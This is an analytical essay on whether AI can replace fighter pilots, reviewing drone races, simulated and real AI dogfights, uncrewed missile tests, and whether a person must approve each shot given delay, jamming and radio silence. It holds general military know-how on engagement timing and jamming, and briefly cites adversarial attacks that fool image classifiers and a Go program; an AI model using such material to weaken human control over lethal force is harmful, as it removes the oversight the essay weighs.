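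Kaufmann and colleagues built an autonomous racing drone called Swift, which won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Its fastest race beat the best human time by half a second. Swift took 40 milliseconds to turn what it sensed into a command, compared with 220 for the expert pilots, and it left the starting podium 120 milliseconds earlier on average. Its camera took 30 pictures a second, a quarter of the rate of the pilots' cameras, but Swift could sense its own acceleration, which a pilot standing on the ground cannot.

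Quick reactions probably explain only part of Swift's lead. It also gained time in tight turns, perhaps because it had learned to plan over a longer stretch of the course than people, who plan about one gate ahead. Swift lost eight races by hitting a gate or the other drone and only two by being slower.

In April 2025, a racing drone from Delft University of Technology beat three human champions in a row in Abu Dhabi. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes how it flew with a single camera and software that adjusted the motors 500 times a second. Its best time for two laps was 16.56 seconds. Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* credits it with faster times than all three champions, but the organisers' results list no finishing time for any of the champions in those races, or for the drone in the final. In the other heats,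 the people who finished took between 19.7 and 24.1 seconds, so the drone was clearly faster, although many racers, human and machine, did not record a time.

MonoRace also had a problem similar to disorientation. In hard turns, the load and vibration exceeded the 16 g that its accelerometer could measure. The false readings made its position estimate wrong, and it crashed. The version that won the time trial completed five of its seven flights. The team reduced the problem by having the software use predicted accelerations whenever the sensor reached its limit.

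A human pilot, Minchan Kim of South Korea, won the next championship, in January 2026, beating the Technology Innovation Institute's drone by five heats to four, according to Dajani's *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (2026). The drone was the fastest autonomous one at the event, with a lap of 12.032 seconds against the runner-up's 12.832, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). Kim often let it take an early lead, flew cleanly and waited for it to crash. In the last heat, the drone clipped a gate and could not recover. A member of its team said that changes in lighting and the disturbed air behind other drones could also disrupt its flight.

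These races show that software can beat the best human pilots at fast, precise flying, but they leave out most of air combat. The gates don't move, and their appearance is known in advance. Swift had no information about its opponent and took the same risks whether ahead or behind. MonoRace could not detect other drones, and in a race between four autonomous drones it flew into one of them. No racer has to identify an enemy, hide from one or decide whether to attack. AI pilots have also fought people in dogfights, which test more of a combat pilot's job.

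### What a quarter of a second costs

Two aircraft closing at 600 metres a second cover 150 metres in a quarter of a second. How much this matters depends on how long the encounter lasts. The table uses that closing speed for the first two rows and assumes that the missile and target close at an average of about 900 metres a second for the other two. It also assumes 10 seconds for judgement.

| Situation | Time available | Share used by a 0.25 s reaction | Share used by 10 s of judgement |
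|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on gun pass, starting at 500 m | 0.8 s | 30% | More than all of it |
| Opponent first seen by eye at 3.7 km | 6 s | 4% | More than all of it |
| Missile fired from 40 km | 45 s | 0.6% | 22% |
| Missile fired from 200 km | 220 s | 0.1% | 5% |

A quarter-second delay takes up less than 1 per cent of the time available in the 40-kilometre missile engagement but almost a third in the gun pass, where it may make the pilot miss the chance to fire.

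The very end of a missile's flight is an exception. An aircraft that starts its final 9 G turn one second before impact moves 44 metres off its path, but one that starts 0.75 seconds before impact moves only 25 metres. Software would time this turn better than a person, although a good missile could often follow it either way.

The last column suggests a better version of the argument from speed. If software could make a judgement in one second that takes a pilot 10, it would save nine seconds, in which a jet flying at 300 metres a second covers 2.7 kilometres. That could decide a missile fight if the judgement is right, but racing times don't measure how well software understands an unclear situation.

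### From guns to missiles

Gun fights, where a quarter of a second matters most, have almost disappeared. Stillion compiled a database of 1,467 claimed victories over fixed-wing combat aircraft between 1965 and 2013. In the 1967 Six-Day War, Israeli pilots made 62 of their 66 claims with guns. Across all conflicts, pilots claimed more than 200 gun kills in the 1970s and 26 in the 1980s. After the 1973 Yom Kippur War, missiles accounted for 440 of 498 claims and guns for 30. A combat jet last shot down another with a gun in May 1988, when an Iranian F-4 hit an Iraqi Su-22.

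Pilots claim more kills than they make, and Stillion thinks the true number is probably less than half the total claimed. The change in weapons is too large for overclaiming to explain.

In the 1991 Gulf War, 16 of the coalition's 33 engagements with Iraqi fixed-wing aircraft took place beyond visual range. Only four of the 33 involved much manoeuvring to get into a firing position. In the long-range fights, American pilots on average detected the enemy on their own radar at 78 kilometres and fired at 19. At the closing speed in Fox's encounter, they had about a minute and a half between detection and launch.

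Ranges have grown since then. In May 2025, a Pakistani fighter shot down an Indian Rafale with a Chinese-made PL-15 missile. Pakistani officials put the distance at around 200 kilometres, according to Dawn. The International Institute for Strategic Studies judged that the battle may have included the longest air-to-air engagement to date, The Wire reported. *Ucraina, record per Putin*, in the Italian newspaper Libero Quotidiano, calls a later Russian kill at 190 kilometres a record, but also lists one at 217 kilometres in 2022. These distances come largely from officials and press reports and are hard to check. *AIM-424 "Malice" Very Long-Range Air-To-Air Missile Emerges From The Shadows* (Rogoway, 2026) revealed in August that the US Navy is also working on a very long-range missile for its fighters.

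At these distances, what a pilot knows matters far more than how fast they react. Shah and Patel (2025), in *How Pakistan shot down India's cutting-edge fighter using Chinese gear*, found that Indian intelligence had misjudged the PL-15's range, which gave the Rafale pilots false confidence that they were far enough away. That mistake came before they took off. In Ukraine, according to VPK.name's *Как воюют Су-35С и МиГ-31БМ*, a Russian account, pilots who were warned of a distant missile launch turned around and flew away. This at least halved the range from which a missile could reach them. A half-turn at 5 G and 250 metres a second takes about 16 seconds, so an earlier warning helps much more than a faster reaction.

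Close combat could still return. The database has only 59 claims from 1990 onwards, and the winners usually had better sensors and radar planes to guide them. Two evenly matched air forces with stealthy aircraft and heavy jamming might not find each other until they were close. Rules of engagement can also lead to fights at close range. In Vietnam, American crews often had to see an aircraft before they could attack it, and they made only two confirmed kills beyond visual range.

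Even then, guns might not decide the fight. A pilot with a modern helmet sight can fire a short-range missile at any opponent they can see, including one behind them. Stillion expects that the aircraft in such fights will often destroy each other. Firing a quarter of a second sooner would not prevent this, because the opponent would usually have several seconds to fire back before the first missile arrived.

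The speed premise therefore holds for stabilising the aircraft, and for manoeuvring it in a close fight or in the last second before a missile arrives. Speed helps in choosing tactics only when the software has assessed the situation correctly. Reaction time is decisive in the engagement decision when the chance to fire lasts about a second, as in a gun pass. At missile range, a person usually has time to decide if the enemy is detected early enough.

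## What AI pilots have done in simulators and in flight

Software can beat an expert pilot in a simulated gun fight, fly a real fighter in a mock dogfight, and steer it towards another jet that its own sensor has found. No public trial has shown that it can make sense of a fight against an enemy who hides, jams its radar and feeds it false targets. In most of the trials the software did not have to find its opponent, which matters more than the score. The premise that machines can do the rest of the pilot's job therefore has good support for flying, but much less for working out what is going on.

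### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, finished a year-long contest among eight teams that had written software to fly a simulated F-16. The winning program, from the Maryland company Heron Systems, then beat a human F-16 pilot 5–0, according to Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted the event. The pilot, known only by his call sign "Banger", had over 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's course for weapons instructors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. He wore a virtual-reality headset and flew with a joystick. He had watched the earlier rounds and tried to dodge Heron's attacks, which kept him alive a little longer, but he never fired a shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

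Lockheed Martin's program, which lost to Heron's in the final, also beat a graduate of the weapons course 5–0. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) explains how it worked. If pilots and software had been evenly matched, the two programs would have won all ten fights only about once in a thousand tries, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

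The software had a large advantage in information. Fifty times a second, the simulator gave each program the exact position, speed and attitude of both aircraft and accepted its next command. Banger had to look for his opponent. Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020) notes that the organisers could give him only part of the information the software had.

The scoring also suited a machine. An aircraft did damage whenever its nose pointed within one degree of the opponent at a range of 500 to 3,000 feet (about 150 to 910 metres), and did it faster at closer range. There were no shells, so the software never had to allow for the target turning while they were in the air.

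Two jets closing head-on at 600 metres a second cross this firing zone in about 1.3 seconds. In that time the software could issue more than 60 commands, while a pilot could react perhaps five times. Pope and colleagues describe their program taking aggressive shots head-on and from the side. The contest therefore tested the kind of fight in which a quarter-second delay in reacting matters most.

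Pope and colleagues trained their program by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical score and gradually favours whatever raises it. The simulator gave points only for damage, and an untrained program would at first have had nothing to learn from because it almost never gets its nose onto a turning opponent. The team therefore added smaller rewards, such as for getting behind the opponent's tail, and penalties, such as for flying too low. They trained three programs with different rewards: one that worked its way into a secure position behind the opponent, one that shot boldly and one that shot cautiously. A fourth program chose among them ten times a second. Training began against easy scripted opponents and moved on to earlier versions of the program itself. Each of the first three programs took up to a month to reach its best performance.

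The team also found that the same program, from the same starting position, sometimes won on one type of graphics processor and lost on another. They suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently. The outputs differed by only about a millionth, but at 50 commands a second the differences built up until the aircraft flew a different path. Training the program on less precise numbers made the results consistent across processors. This is some reason to test the copy that will fly, rather than assume it will be as good as other copies of the same program.

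*AlphaDogfight Trials*, from Johns Hopkins APL, concluded that software could surpass human experts. That seems right for manoeuvring in a gun fight when both positions are known. Aviation Today (2020) reported that Justin Mock, an Air Force weapons school graduate who co-hosted the event, called Heron's aim "superhuman" but warned that the simulation was a long way from real F-16 training. Most Vietnam-era aircrew who were shot down never knew an attack was coming, and the contest could not test that kind of failure.

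### From the simulator to a real F-16

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to let experimental software fly a real jet. In September 2023 it flew a mock dogfight against a crewed F-16, with a pilot on board the X-62A in case the software failed, according to The War Zone's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025). Soha's *X-62 VISTA điều khiển bằng AI thực hiện thành công 27 vụ*, a Vietnamese account, puts the series at 21 test flights, in which the aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other at a combined speed of about 1,900 kilometres an hour. At that distance and speed, two jets flying straight at each other would collide in little more than a second.

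These flights are good evidence that skills learned in a simulator carry over to a real aircraft, with real turbulence and control delays. They are weaker evidence of whether the software would beat a human pilot, and no score appears to have been published. The best-known verdict comes from Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force. *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*, by Hatch and Kozaitis, reports that he rode in the front seat on 2 May 2024. He afterwards described "roughly an even fight" between the software and an experienced pilot.

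An even fight is a much weaker result than 5–0. The human in a real cockpit had a proper view and could feel the aircraft move, which probably explains some of the difference. But Kendall was giving an impression, and he headed a service that planned to buy large numbers of uncrewed jets.

The Air Force also overstated what the aircraft had done, claiming in a press release that neither Kendall nor the safety pilot had touched the controls during the entire flight. *Ready, Fire, Aim* (2025), by Browne, Harp and two other Air Force officers, reports that this was false and that the software had flown only certain limited parts of the test flights. Air Force public affairs corrected the release when the officers asked about it. They write that the X-62A could not take off, fly to the test area, set up the dogfight, end it safely, return or land without help. It also could not fight unless the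 opposing aircraft sent it a continuous, high-quality feed of information.

The position feed is by far the most serious item on that list, because an enemy will not transmit its position. Landing was a limit of this test aircraft, since the X-47B had already landed itself on a carrier. The software in the X-62A flew a real jet, but it was solving the same problem as the software in the 2020 simulator, and both were given the opponent's position.

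Such mock dogfights have since become routine, and DARPA's next aim is combat beyond visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*.

### Dodging missiles and fighting at long range

In 2025, students at the Test Pilot School tested software that tried to evade surface-to-air missiles while flying the X-62A, in a project called Have Remy. A lieutenant who sat in the front seat while neither he nor the pilot behind him was flying told Aerospace America that it was "extremely nauseating". The missiles were simulated, according to Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026), so the flights tested the evasive maneuvers but not whether a real sensor would detect a real missile in time.

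Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* reports that the students covered more than 100 test points, each a planned trial under set conditions. The company says that the skill transferred well from simulation to flight, and that engineers could reproduce odd in-flight behaviour in the simulator and correct it within hours. It gives no figure for how often the aircraft escaped. That figure would be useful because the last second before impact is one of the few moments in missile combat when machine timing should help.

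The Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing started with long-range combat. Helsing's program, Centaur, took control of a Gripen E fighter on three flights over the Baltic in May and June 2025. On the third, on 3 June, it flew against a crewed Gripen D. Centaur manoeuvred for position and cued the safety pilot to fire a simulated missile. The pilot could take back control at any moment, according to Helsing (2025).

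Centaur's information was closer to what a real pilot has. Its data came from the Gripen's own sensors, and a radar aircraft gave both sides more targeting data, The War Zone reported. EDR Magazine's *Saab achieves AI milestone with Gripen E* (2025) reports that the team switched off the command-and-control data in some runs to see how the software performed without it. Neither company has said how well it performed.

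Helsing claims that Centaur has "human-level capabilities" in controlling aircraft during complex missions. Marcus Wandt, the Saab test pilot who flew with it, said more cautiously that it was "not a given" that a pilot would beat an opponent with AI support. Neither statement includes a score. The flights showed that software can fly a fighter through a long-range engagement against a real aircraft. The whole project took less than six months. Helsing trained Centaur by having it fight copies of itself, which gave it decades of simulated flying in about a day.

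### Two missile shots

In late 2025, two uncrewed jets fired air-to-air missiles at target drones and hit them. The Strategist's *Not today, but soon* (2026) explains that one aircraft did considerably more of the work itself than the other.

Turkey's Kizilelma went first, on 30 November. It detected and tracked a jet-powered target, then shot it down with a medium-range missile guided by the aircraft's own radar. Crewed F-16s flew alongside, and The Strategist reasonably guesses that somebody in one of them most likely gave permission to fire, since the manufacturer and the Turkish air force would have wanted tight control of a first test.

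Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat had more help. The crew of a Super Hornet fighter found, identified and tracked the target and passed the data on. The Ghost Bat manoeuvred into a firing position and fired after an operator aboard a Wedgetail radar aircraft gave permission. It may have relied on the Super Hornet because it had no radar of its own, but sharing targets this way is useful even when the firing aircraft has radar, because it can keep that radar off.

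Both shots show that an uncrewed jet can carry, aim and launch a modern missile, but neither target was an enemy fighter trying to survive. In the Australian test, people detected and identified the target and decided to engage it. People probably also made the engagement decision in the Turkish test.

### Twenty-seven intercepts

In April 2026 the X-62A intercepted a crewed T-38 trainer without using a feed from the T-38. In a programme called HAVE HEAT, the X-62A carried an infrared search-and-track pod, which finds aircraft by their heat, and software used the pod's live data to steer the jet into position. It made 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026).

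In 2024, people locked onto the target and the software flew the aircraft. This time the software did both, an Air Force spokesman said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. Earlier X-62A tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts*. Real sensor readings, by contrast, are often ambiguous, incomplete and noisy, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*. The pod also emits no signal, so an aircraft using it can approach without revealing itself by radar.

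The software apparently used only its own aircraft's sensors for targeting. The accounts from Lockheed Martin and from the Air Force, in Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, both describe the pod as the source and don't mention data from the T-38, but they don't rule out other help. An infrared sensor measures a target's direction well but does not directly measure its distance, and neither organisation has explained how the software worked out the range. It is also not public whether anyone told the software roughly where to look. Finding one known aircraft in a reserved piece of sky is much easier than finding an unknown number of aircraft anywhere within 100 kilometres.

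The 27 successes are also weak evidence of reliability without the number of attempts, which nobody has published. Even if every attempt succeeded, a system that failed one time in ten would succeed 27 times in a row about 6 per cent of the time. And it would help to know whether the T-38 turned to escape.

Three months later, on 16 July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that software was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit, under a programme called VENOM. The kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged, and a pilot on board can switch between human and AI control. The announcement mentions no opponent and no combat result. The Air Force now has several such jets, so it can test fights between groups of aircraft, which it could not do with the single experimental X-62A.

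### The case that the hard part is missing

Browne and colleagues give the fullest argument that such demonstrations mislead. One of the four is Michael Byrnes, who claimed in 2014 that machines would do every step of the OODA loop better than people. The new article still accepts that software can solve the geometry of a dogfight, but it abandons the claim that a machine will also interpret the situation better. Without that claim, his FQ-X is a very agile aircraft that may be unable to identify whom to attack.

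Their argument starts with perception. There is no clear map of the battle from which software could pick the best move, though optimists assume one. A pilot's displays may show friends as enemies, show aircraft that do not exist, or miss real ones. Pilots piece together what is happening from sources that contradict each other, and a good pilot notices when the picture stops making sense and looks for more information. Programs that play chess or Go don't have to do this because they receive the complete position. As an everyday example of machine perception failing, they cite a fatal crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry without braking or steering, though a person could have seen the lorry for five seconds beforehand.

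They also point to a shortage of training data. The United States shot down crewed combat aircraft in 1999 and 2017, but has not done so since. The existing records are often classified, scattered or out of date. Simulation can produce any amount of data, but only about situations its designers thought of, which will not include an enemy's best tricks. Software copes badly when conditions differ even slightly from its training. A program for detecting breast cancer fell from 93 per cent accuracy to 70 per cent when researchers moved it to a different hospital, where details such as the lighting and the patients differed. Human wingmen haven't seen everything when they arrive either, but their instructors train them to deal with surprises.

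Deception makes both of these problems worse. Researchers put small stickers on a stop sign, and an image-recognition program classified it as a speed limit sign with over 90 per cent confidence. Others altered radar images in ways nobody could see, and programs misidentified military vehicles up to 64 per cent of the time. US Marines got past a DARPA surveillance system by hiding under a cardboard box, turning somersaults and pretending to be trees. The programs often gave wrong answers with high confidence scores, so their users had no warning.

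One of the examples is less damning than the article suggests. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that a program trained to find blind spots in KataGo, a superhuman Go program, beat it in more than 97 per cent of games. Browne and colleagues cite the study but attribute that record to amateurs. A strong amateur did later learn the method and win with it. The example still shows that a brilliant program can have a serious weakness, but researchers needed a great deal of access to KataGo to find it, and an enemy would not normally have that kind of access to a fighter's software.

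The authors therefore conclude that the barriers are closer to permanent limits than to engineering problems that can be solved with money. They would keep autonomous fighters in research and testing until the aircraft have shown real combat value, and they argue that having a nearby pilot supervise the aircraft does not remove the difficulty.

### How their case stands in 2026

Later events have weakened the comparison with cars most. Browne and colleagues wrote that Waymo and its rival Cruise had "yet to successfully deploy" fully autonomous vehicles, and asked how the military could expect software to fight in the air if it could not drive across a well-mapped city. That argument no longer works, because software can now drive across a city. Waymo's driverless taxis give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*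 (2026). Over more than 270 million driverless miles, the company found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Waymo's success doesn't show that software can fight in the air. Waymo relied on detailed maps and an enormous amount of real driving, and almost nobody on the road was trying to fool its cars. Even after hundreds of millions of miles, the system misread an unusual scene, which is the kind of failure the authors had in mind. The same Fortune article reports that several of the cars drove into a construction closure, and one tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. A taxi that can't interpret a scene can usually stop at the side of the road, whereas a fighter would have to break off and go home, which is safer than guessing but may leave its side with one missile too few.

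The analogy now supports the narrower claim that machine perception becomes good where there is plenty of real experience to learn from and remains weak at the edges of that experience. The argument then depends mostly on the shortage of data.

The shortage is not very serious for manoeuvring. Engineers can model how an F-16 flies accurately enough that software trained in a simulator could fly the real one, and Have Remy and Centaur also suggest that simulation is adequate for this. For an enemy's tactics, sensors and jamming, simulation is only as good as the intelligence that goes into it. A program that fights copies of itself will learn moves that no pilot has thought of, but only moves that the simulator allows.

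Human pilots also lack combat experience, and for the same reason. Hardly any American pilot now flying has shot down another aircraft. The paper answers that people carry knowledge over from one situation to another and machines can't. This is plainly true of people, and it was a fair description of the narrow programs in these trials. But the technology is changing very fast, so the limits of those programs are weak support for calling the barrier permanent.

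Within a year, HAVE HEAT removed one of the article's objections about perception. Centaur had already weakened it in June 2025, at about the time the article came out, by working from the Gripen's sensors against a real aircraft. But the article had also said that even if software could detect and label objects, a large gap would remain between that and understanding an imperfect picture. In HAVE HEAT, the software detected and tracked one heat source, a T-38. It did not have to decide whether the aircraft was hostile, whether a second one was hiding behind it or whether the situation was a trap.

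Their argument from deception has hardly been tested, because no public flight has included an opponent who was trying to deceive the software. Some laboratory results may exaggerate the danger, because changing an image inside a computer is easier than producing the same change from outside, at long range, in a fast-moving aircraft's sensor. People also fall for deception, and sometimes make terrible mistakes without it, as in the Black Hawk shootdown of 1994. There is no comparison of how often pilots and software make mistakes when someone is working hard to mislead them. DARPA's programme manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, said in July 2026 that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat software performs, and how far people can trust it, in the confusion of modern war.

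### Shown, not shown and not disclosed

| Task | Best public evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvring in a close fight | Ten wins out of ten in simulators; repeated mock dogfights in a real F-16 | Scores from the real flights |
| Dodging a missile | More than 100 test points against simulated missiles | The escape rate, and any test with a real sensor |
| Manoeuvring for a long-range shot | Centaur against a crewed Gripen | Who won, and how it did with command data switched off |
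| Finding and tracking a target | 27 infrared intercepts of a T-38; Kizilelma tracking a drone with its own radar | The number of failures, and tests with several aircraft or one that hides |
| Launching a missile | Hits on target drones by Kizilelma and the MQ-28 | A target that fights back |
| Telling friend from enemy and seeing through decoys | None | Any public test |

The evidence in the top rows of the table is strong enough to support removing people from control of manoeuvring, at least in a close fight where the software knows where every aircraft is. The last row covers a large part of what a pilot does before deciding to fire, and for that work the premise rests on forecasts.

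Secrecy makes it hard to be more exact. Air forces have reasons to hide both a program that wins easily and one that fails, so an unpublished score is not evidence either way. Companies like to announce good news, so a count of successes without the number of attempts deserves some doubt. The next tests should be more informative. The Air Force plans to resume more elaborate flights of the X-62A in early 2027 with a new radar, and DARPA intends to use the converted F-16s for fights beyond visual range with several aircraft, where the software will have to identify the other aircraft.

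## Whether an empty cockpit requires a machine to decide when to fire

An air force can take the pilot out of an aircraft, let software fly it, and still have a person decide when it fires. An empty cockpit requires a machine to make that decision only if nobody outside the aircraft can make it in time. That could be true because radio signals take too long, the enemy jams them, or the aircraft has to stay silent to stay hidden. Delay matters very little in missile combat. Jamming is a serious problem, but it is at least as good a reason to put a pilot back on board as to let a machine decide when to fire.

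### Delay

Commands to a distant drone often pass through a satellite in geostationary orbit, 35,786 kilometres up. At the speed of light, the trip up and down takes between 0.24 and 0.28 seconds. The operator has to receive a picture before responding to it, so one exchange requires two of these trips and takes about half a second. Compressing and encrypting the video adds more delay, and commonly quoted totals for drones like the Reaper are one to two seconds.

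For each of several links, the table gives the minimum time for one exchange, how much closer two aircraft closing at 600 metres a second get in that time, and how much of a missile's 45-second flight from 40 kilometres the exchange takes up.

| Link | One exchange | Distance closed | Share of 45 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct radio over 100 km | 0.0007 s | 0.4 m | Almost nothing |
| Satellite 550 km up | 0.007 s | 4 m | Almost nothing |
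| Geostationary satellite | 0.5 s | 300 m | 1% |
| Geostationary satellite, slow video | 2 s | 1,200 m | 4% |

Nobody could fly a dogfight by hand through a two-second delay. For years, air forces kept a separate crew near the runway to land Reapers over a direct radio link and avoid the satellite delay. Delay is therefore a good reason to give the manoeuvring to software, but someone who only approves a missile launch can easily tolerate it. If that person needs 10 seconds to judge the situation, the satellite link adds half a second.

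In a gun fight, however, a head-on pass lasts about 0.8 seconds, and a half-second delay plus a quarter-second reaction would take up nearly all of that time. An operator on the ground could approve the attack before the pass began but would not have time to approve the shot itself.

The person deciding when to fire can also be in another aircraft, much closer to the drone than an operator using a satellite link. A fighter pilot 100 kilometres from the drone has no noticeable delay. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?* recommends that pilots in the air direct uninhabited aircraft when a mission needs quick adjustments, and that command centres do so when concentrating force matters more.

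### Jamming

A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies that a receiver is using. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so a closer transmitter has an advantage. If a controller 20 kilometres from a drone and a jammer 100 kilometres from it have equal power and similar antennas, the controller's signal arrives 25 times as strong as the noise. A geostationary satellite is about 180 times as far away as a jammer at 200 kilometres, so at equal power its signal would arrive about 32,000 times weaker. A dish that points at the sky makes up for much of this difference, though perhaps not enough. The stronger signal at short range is much of the appeal of controlling drones from a nearby fighter. The curve of the Earth is not much of an obstacle, since two aircraft at 10,000 metres have a clear line of sight at more than 700 kilometres.

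Approving a shot also takes much less radio capacity than flying the aircraft remotely. Live video might need 2 million bits a second, while a description of the target and a yes or no could need only 2,000. At the same transmitter power, each bit of the slower message carries 1,000 times as much energy, which makes it much harder to jam. An approval may therefore still get through when jamming has made remote piloting impossible.

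Some jamming will succeed anyway. An aircraft that cannot ask for permission to fire could still leave, or carry out orders that a person gave earlier, so losing the link doesn't mean that it should fire without permission. A pilot on board would need no link. Anyone who expects jamming to defeat every link therefore has as much reason to reject premise 4, at least for the missions concerned, as to accept premise 5. Browne and colleagues take the first option. They want the US Air Force to keep buying advanced crewed fighters, improve its data links, and buy only enough early drones for realistic experiments.

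### Radio silence

Transmitting can give away an aircraft's position, and Byrnes counts switching off the data links during an engagement among the tactical benefits of autonomy. But a drone that isn't transmitting can still receive an order to attack or hold fire, provided that the person giving the order has another source of information about the target, such as the crewed fighter in the Ghost Bat's missile test.

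If the drone alone can detect the target, it has to break radio silence to request permission to fire. A request of 1,000 bits, sent at a million bits a second, lasts a thousandth of a second, and a narrow beam aimed at a friendly aircraft is hard for anyone else to pick up. Sending it still carries some risk, and the controller's reply may reveal the controller too. The need for silence is a reason to keep messages short and rare, and it would rule out requests only where even one short burst was too dangerous.

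### "If the human is in the loop, you will lose"

Kendall gave the best-known statement of the competitive argument on 2 December 2023, while he was Secretary of the Air Force. "If the human is in the loop, you will lose," he told the Reagan National Defense Forum, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. He allowed for human supervision, but added that "if you try to intervene you are going to lose". On that view, the supervisor's veto is useless in practice. US policy had never required a person in the loop for lethal force, as Breaking Defense (2024) pointed out, so he was not proposing to break any rule.

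The strongest form of the argument holds even if nobody wants machines to kill. Suppose that two equally matched air forces must each choose whether to require a person's consent before firing, and that waiting for consent loses fights. An air force that drops the requirement beats a rival that keeps it and stays even with a rival that has also dropped it. Each therefore does better by dropping the requirement, whatever the other does, even if both would prefer that both kept it.

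A treaty might hold both of them back, but Kendall (2026) argues in *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons* that nobody could enforce one. The difference between human control and full autonomy is a trigger, which in a modern weapon is a switch, probably a digital one. A state could secretly enable the software to close it. Inspectors would need detailed designs and access that no state would grant. Kendall also expects some states and armed groups to go ahead with autonomous weapons despite ethical concerns.

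However, a rival's choice does not show which loop to automate. If enemy fighters keep outmanoeuvring yours, you have a reason to automate manoeuvring. *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (Moscioni, 2025) reports that DARPA has described a division of labour for collaborative combat aircraft. A person may select and rank the targets and pick the weapon, while software handles the details of manoeuvre and engagement tactics.

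Kendall's own evidence shows that software can manoeuvre a jet skilfully, but it has no bearing on the decision about whom to shoot. Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026) reports that in July he again described his flight in the X-62A. Whenever the jet sank to the 10,000-foot floor set for the exercise, the software brought it back up and resumed the manoeuvre.

A better version of the argument relies on the number of drones per pilot instead of the pilot's reflexes. Suppose one pilot controls five drones, each drone finds a different target at the same moment, and the pilot needs 10 seconds to judge each request. The fifth answer comes after 50 seconds. An enemy missile fired from 40 kilometres away when the requests came in would have arrived after 45 seconds. An air force could respond with more controllers, fewer drones for each, or a single approval for a whole formation, but each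 of these has drawbacks that a rival would avoid by letting its drones fire without approval.

Kendall has taken more than one position. In May 2024 he said he would trust the X-62A's software to decide whether to launch weapons (KSL, *An AI-controlled fighter jet took the Air Force leader*). He also said humans would always oversee the use of weapons (Fortune, 2024). By July 2026, out of office, he was arguing that once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, and one is confident of that, "let the AI do it". This argument rests on accuracy, so it would hold even with a perfect link and plenty of time. But no public trial has tested whether fighter software can tell friend from enemy, so there is little basis yet for the confidence he requires.

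### Between full control and none

An air force can choose among several arrangements, and the main difference between them is what happens when the link fails.

| Arrangement | When a person decides | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approval from a nearby crewed aircraft | Just before each shot | The drone holds fire |
| Veto | In a short interval before each shot | The drone fires, unless its designers add a rule against it |
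| Pre-authorised engagement | Minutes or hours earlier, for a set area, time and type of target | The drone goes on firing within its limits |
| Approval plus return to base | Just before each shot | The drone holds fire and goes home |

Requiring a human to approve each strike and allowing a human to veto it look similar while the communications link works. Once an enemy jams the link, a drone that needs approval holds fire, while one subject only to a veto can go ahead. A plain veto therefore offers the least protection in the conditions that people cite when they argue for autonomy. Designers can make the drone hold fire whenever it loses contact, but then jamming disarms it as easily as one that needs approval.

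Pilots already authorise attacks in advance to some extent. A pilot who fires from 200 kilometres makes the decision more than three and a half minutes before the missile arrives, and a missile with its own radar can finish the attack without further permission. Ordering a drone to attack any fighter in a block of sky for the next 20 minutes lengthens the interval between decision and impact, so more can change. An airliner flying at 250 metres a second crosses 100 kilometres in under seven minutes, so a block that was empty of civilians when the person approved the attack may not stay empty. The software must then recognise the airliner, and the soundness of the person's decision depends on how reliably it can do so.

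Returning to base is the most cautious choice, but it takes an aircraft out of the fight, which is what the enemy wants from jamming. Major General Evan Dertien, then commander of the Air Force Test Center, suggested in 2023 that a drone might instead position itself to restore the connection, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force preparing for 'tethered' and 'untethered' CCA drone operations*. It could also keep searching, jamming enemy radars or acting as a decoy, none of which requires it to fire.

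### Byrnes's phases, and who is aboard the target

Byrnes emphasized machine speed but did not conclude that the machine should have unrestricted authority to kill. He proposed splitting an engagement into five phases, drawn from a chapter on how wolves hunt: searching, stalking, closure, capture and kill. Roughly, the aircraft finds a target, approaches unnoticed, closes the distance, gets into a firing position and fires. Planners would set the degree of autonomy separately for each phase. The aircraft could operate alone and stay hard to detect for most of the engagement, then contact its operator at the points where the moral question outweighs the risk of transmitting.

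He compared this with existing practice in air strikes near friendly troops. A controller on the ground directs the attack under one of three types of control, and each type leaves the pilot a different amount of freedom.

The scheme suits missile combat, where there is usually time to ask the operator for consent between closure and kill. It suits his own gun-armed FQ-X less well, because capture and kill might be less than a second apart. The operator would have to consent before closure, and so before the aircraft has seen its target up close. A human would still make the engagement decision, but with poorer information.

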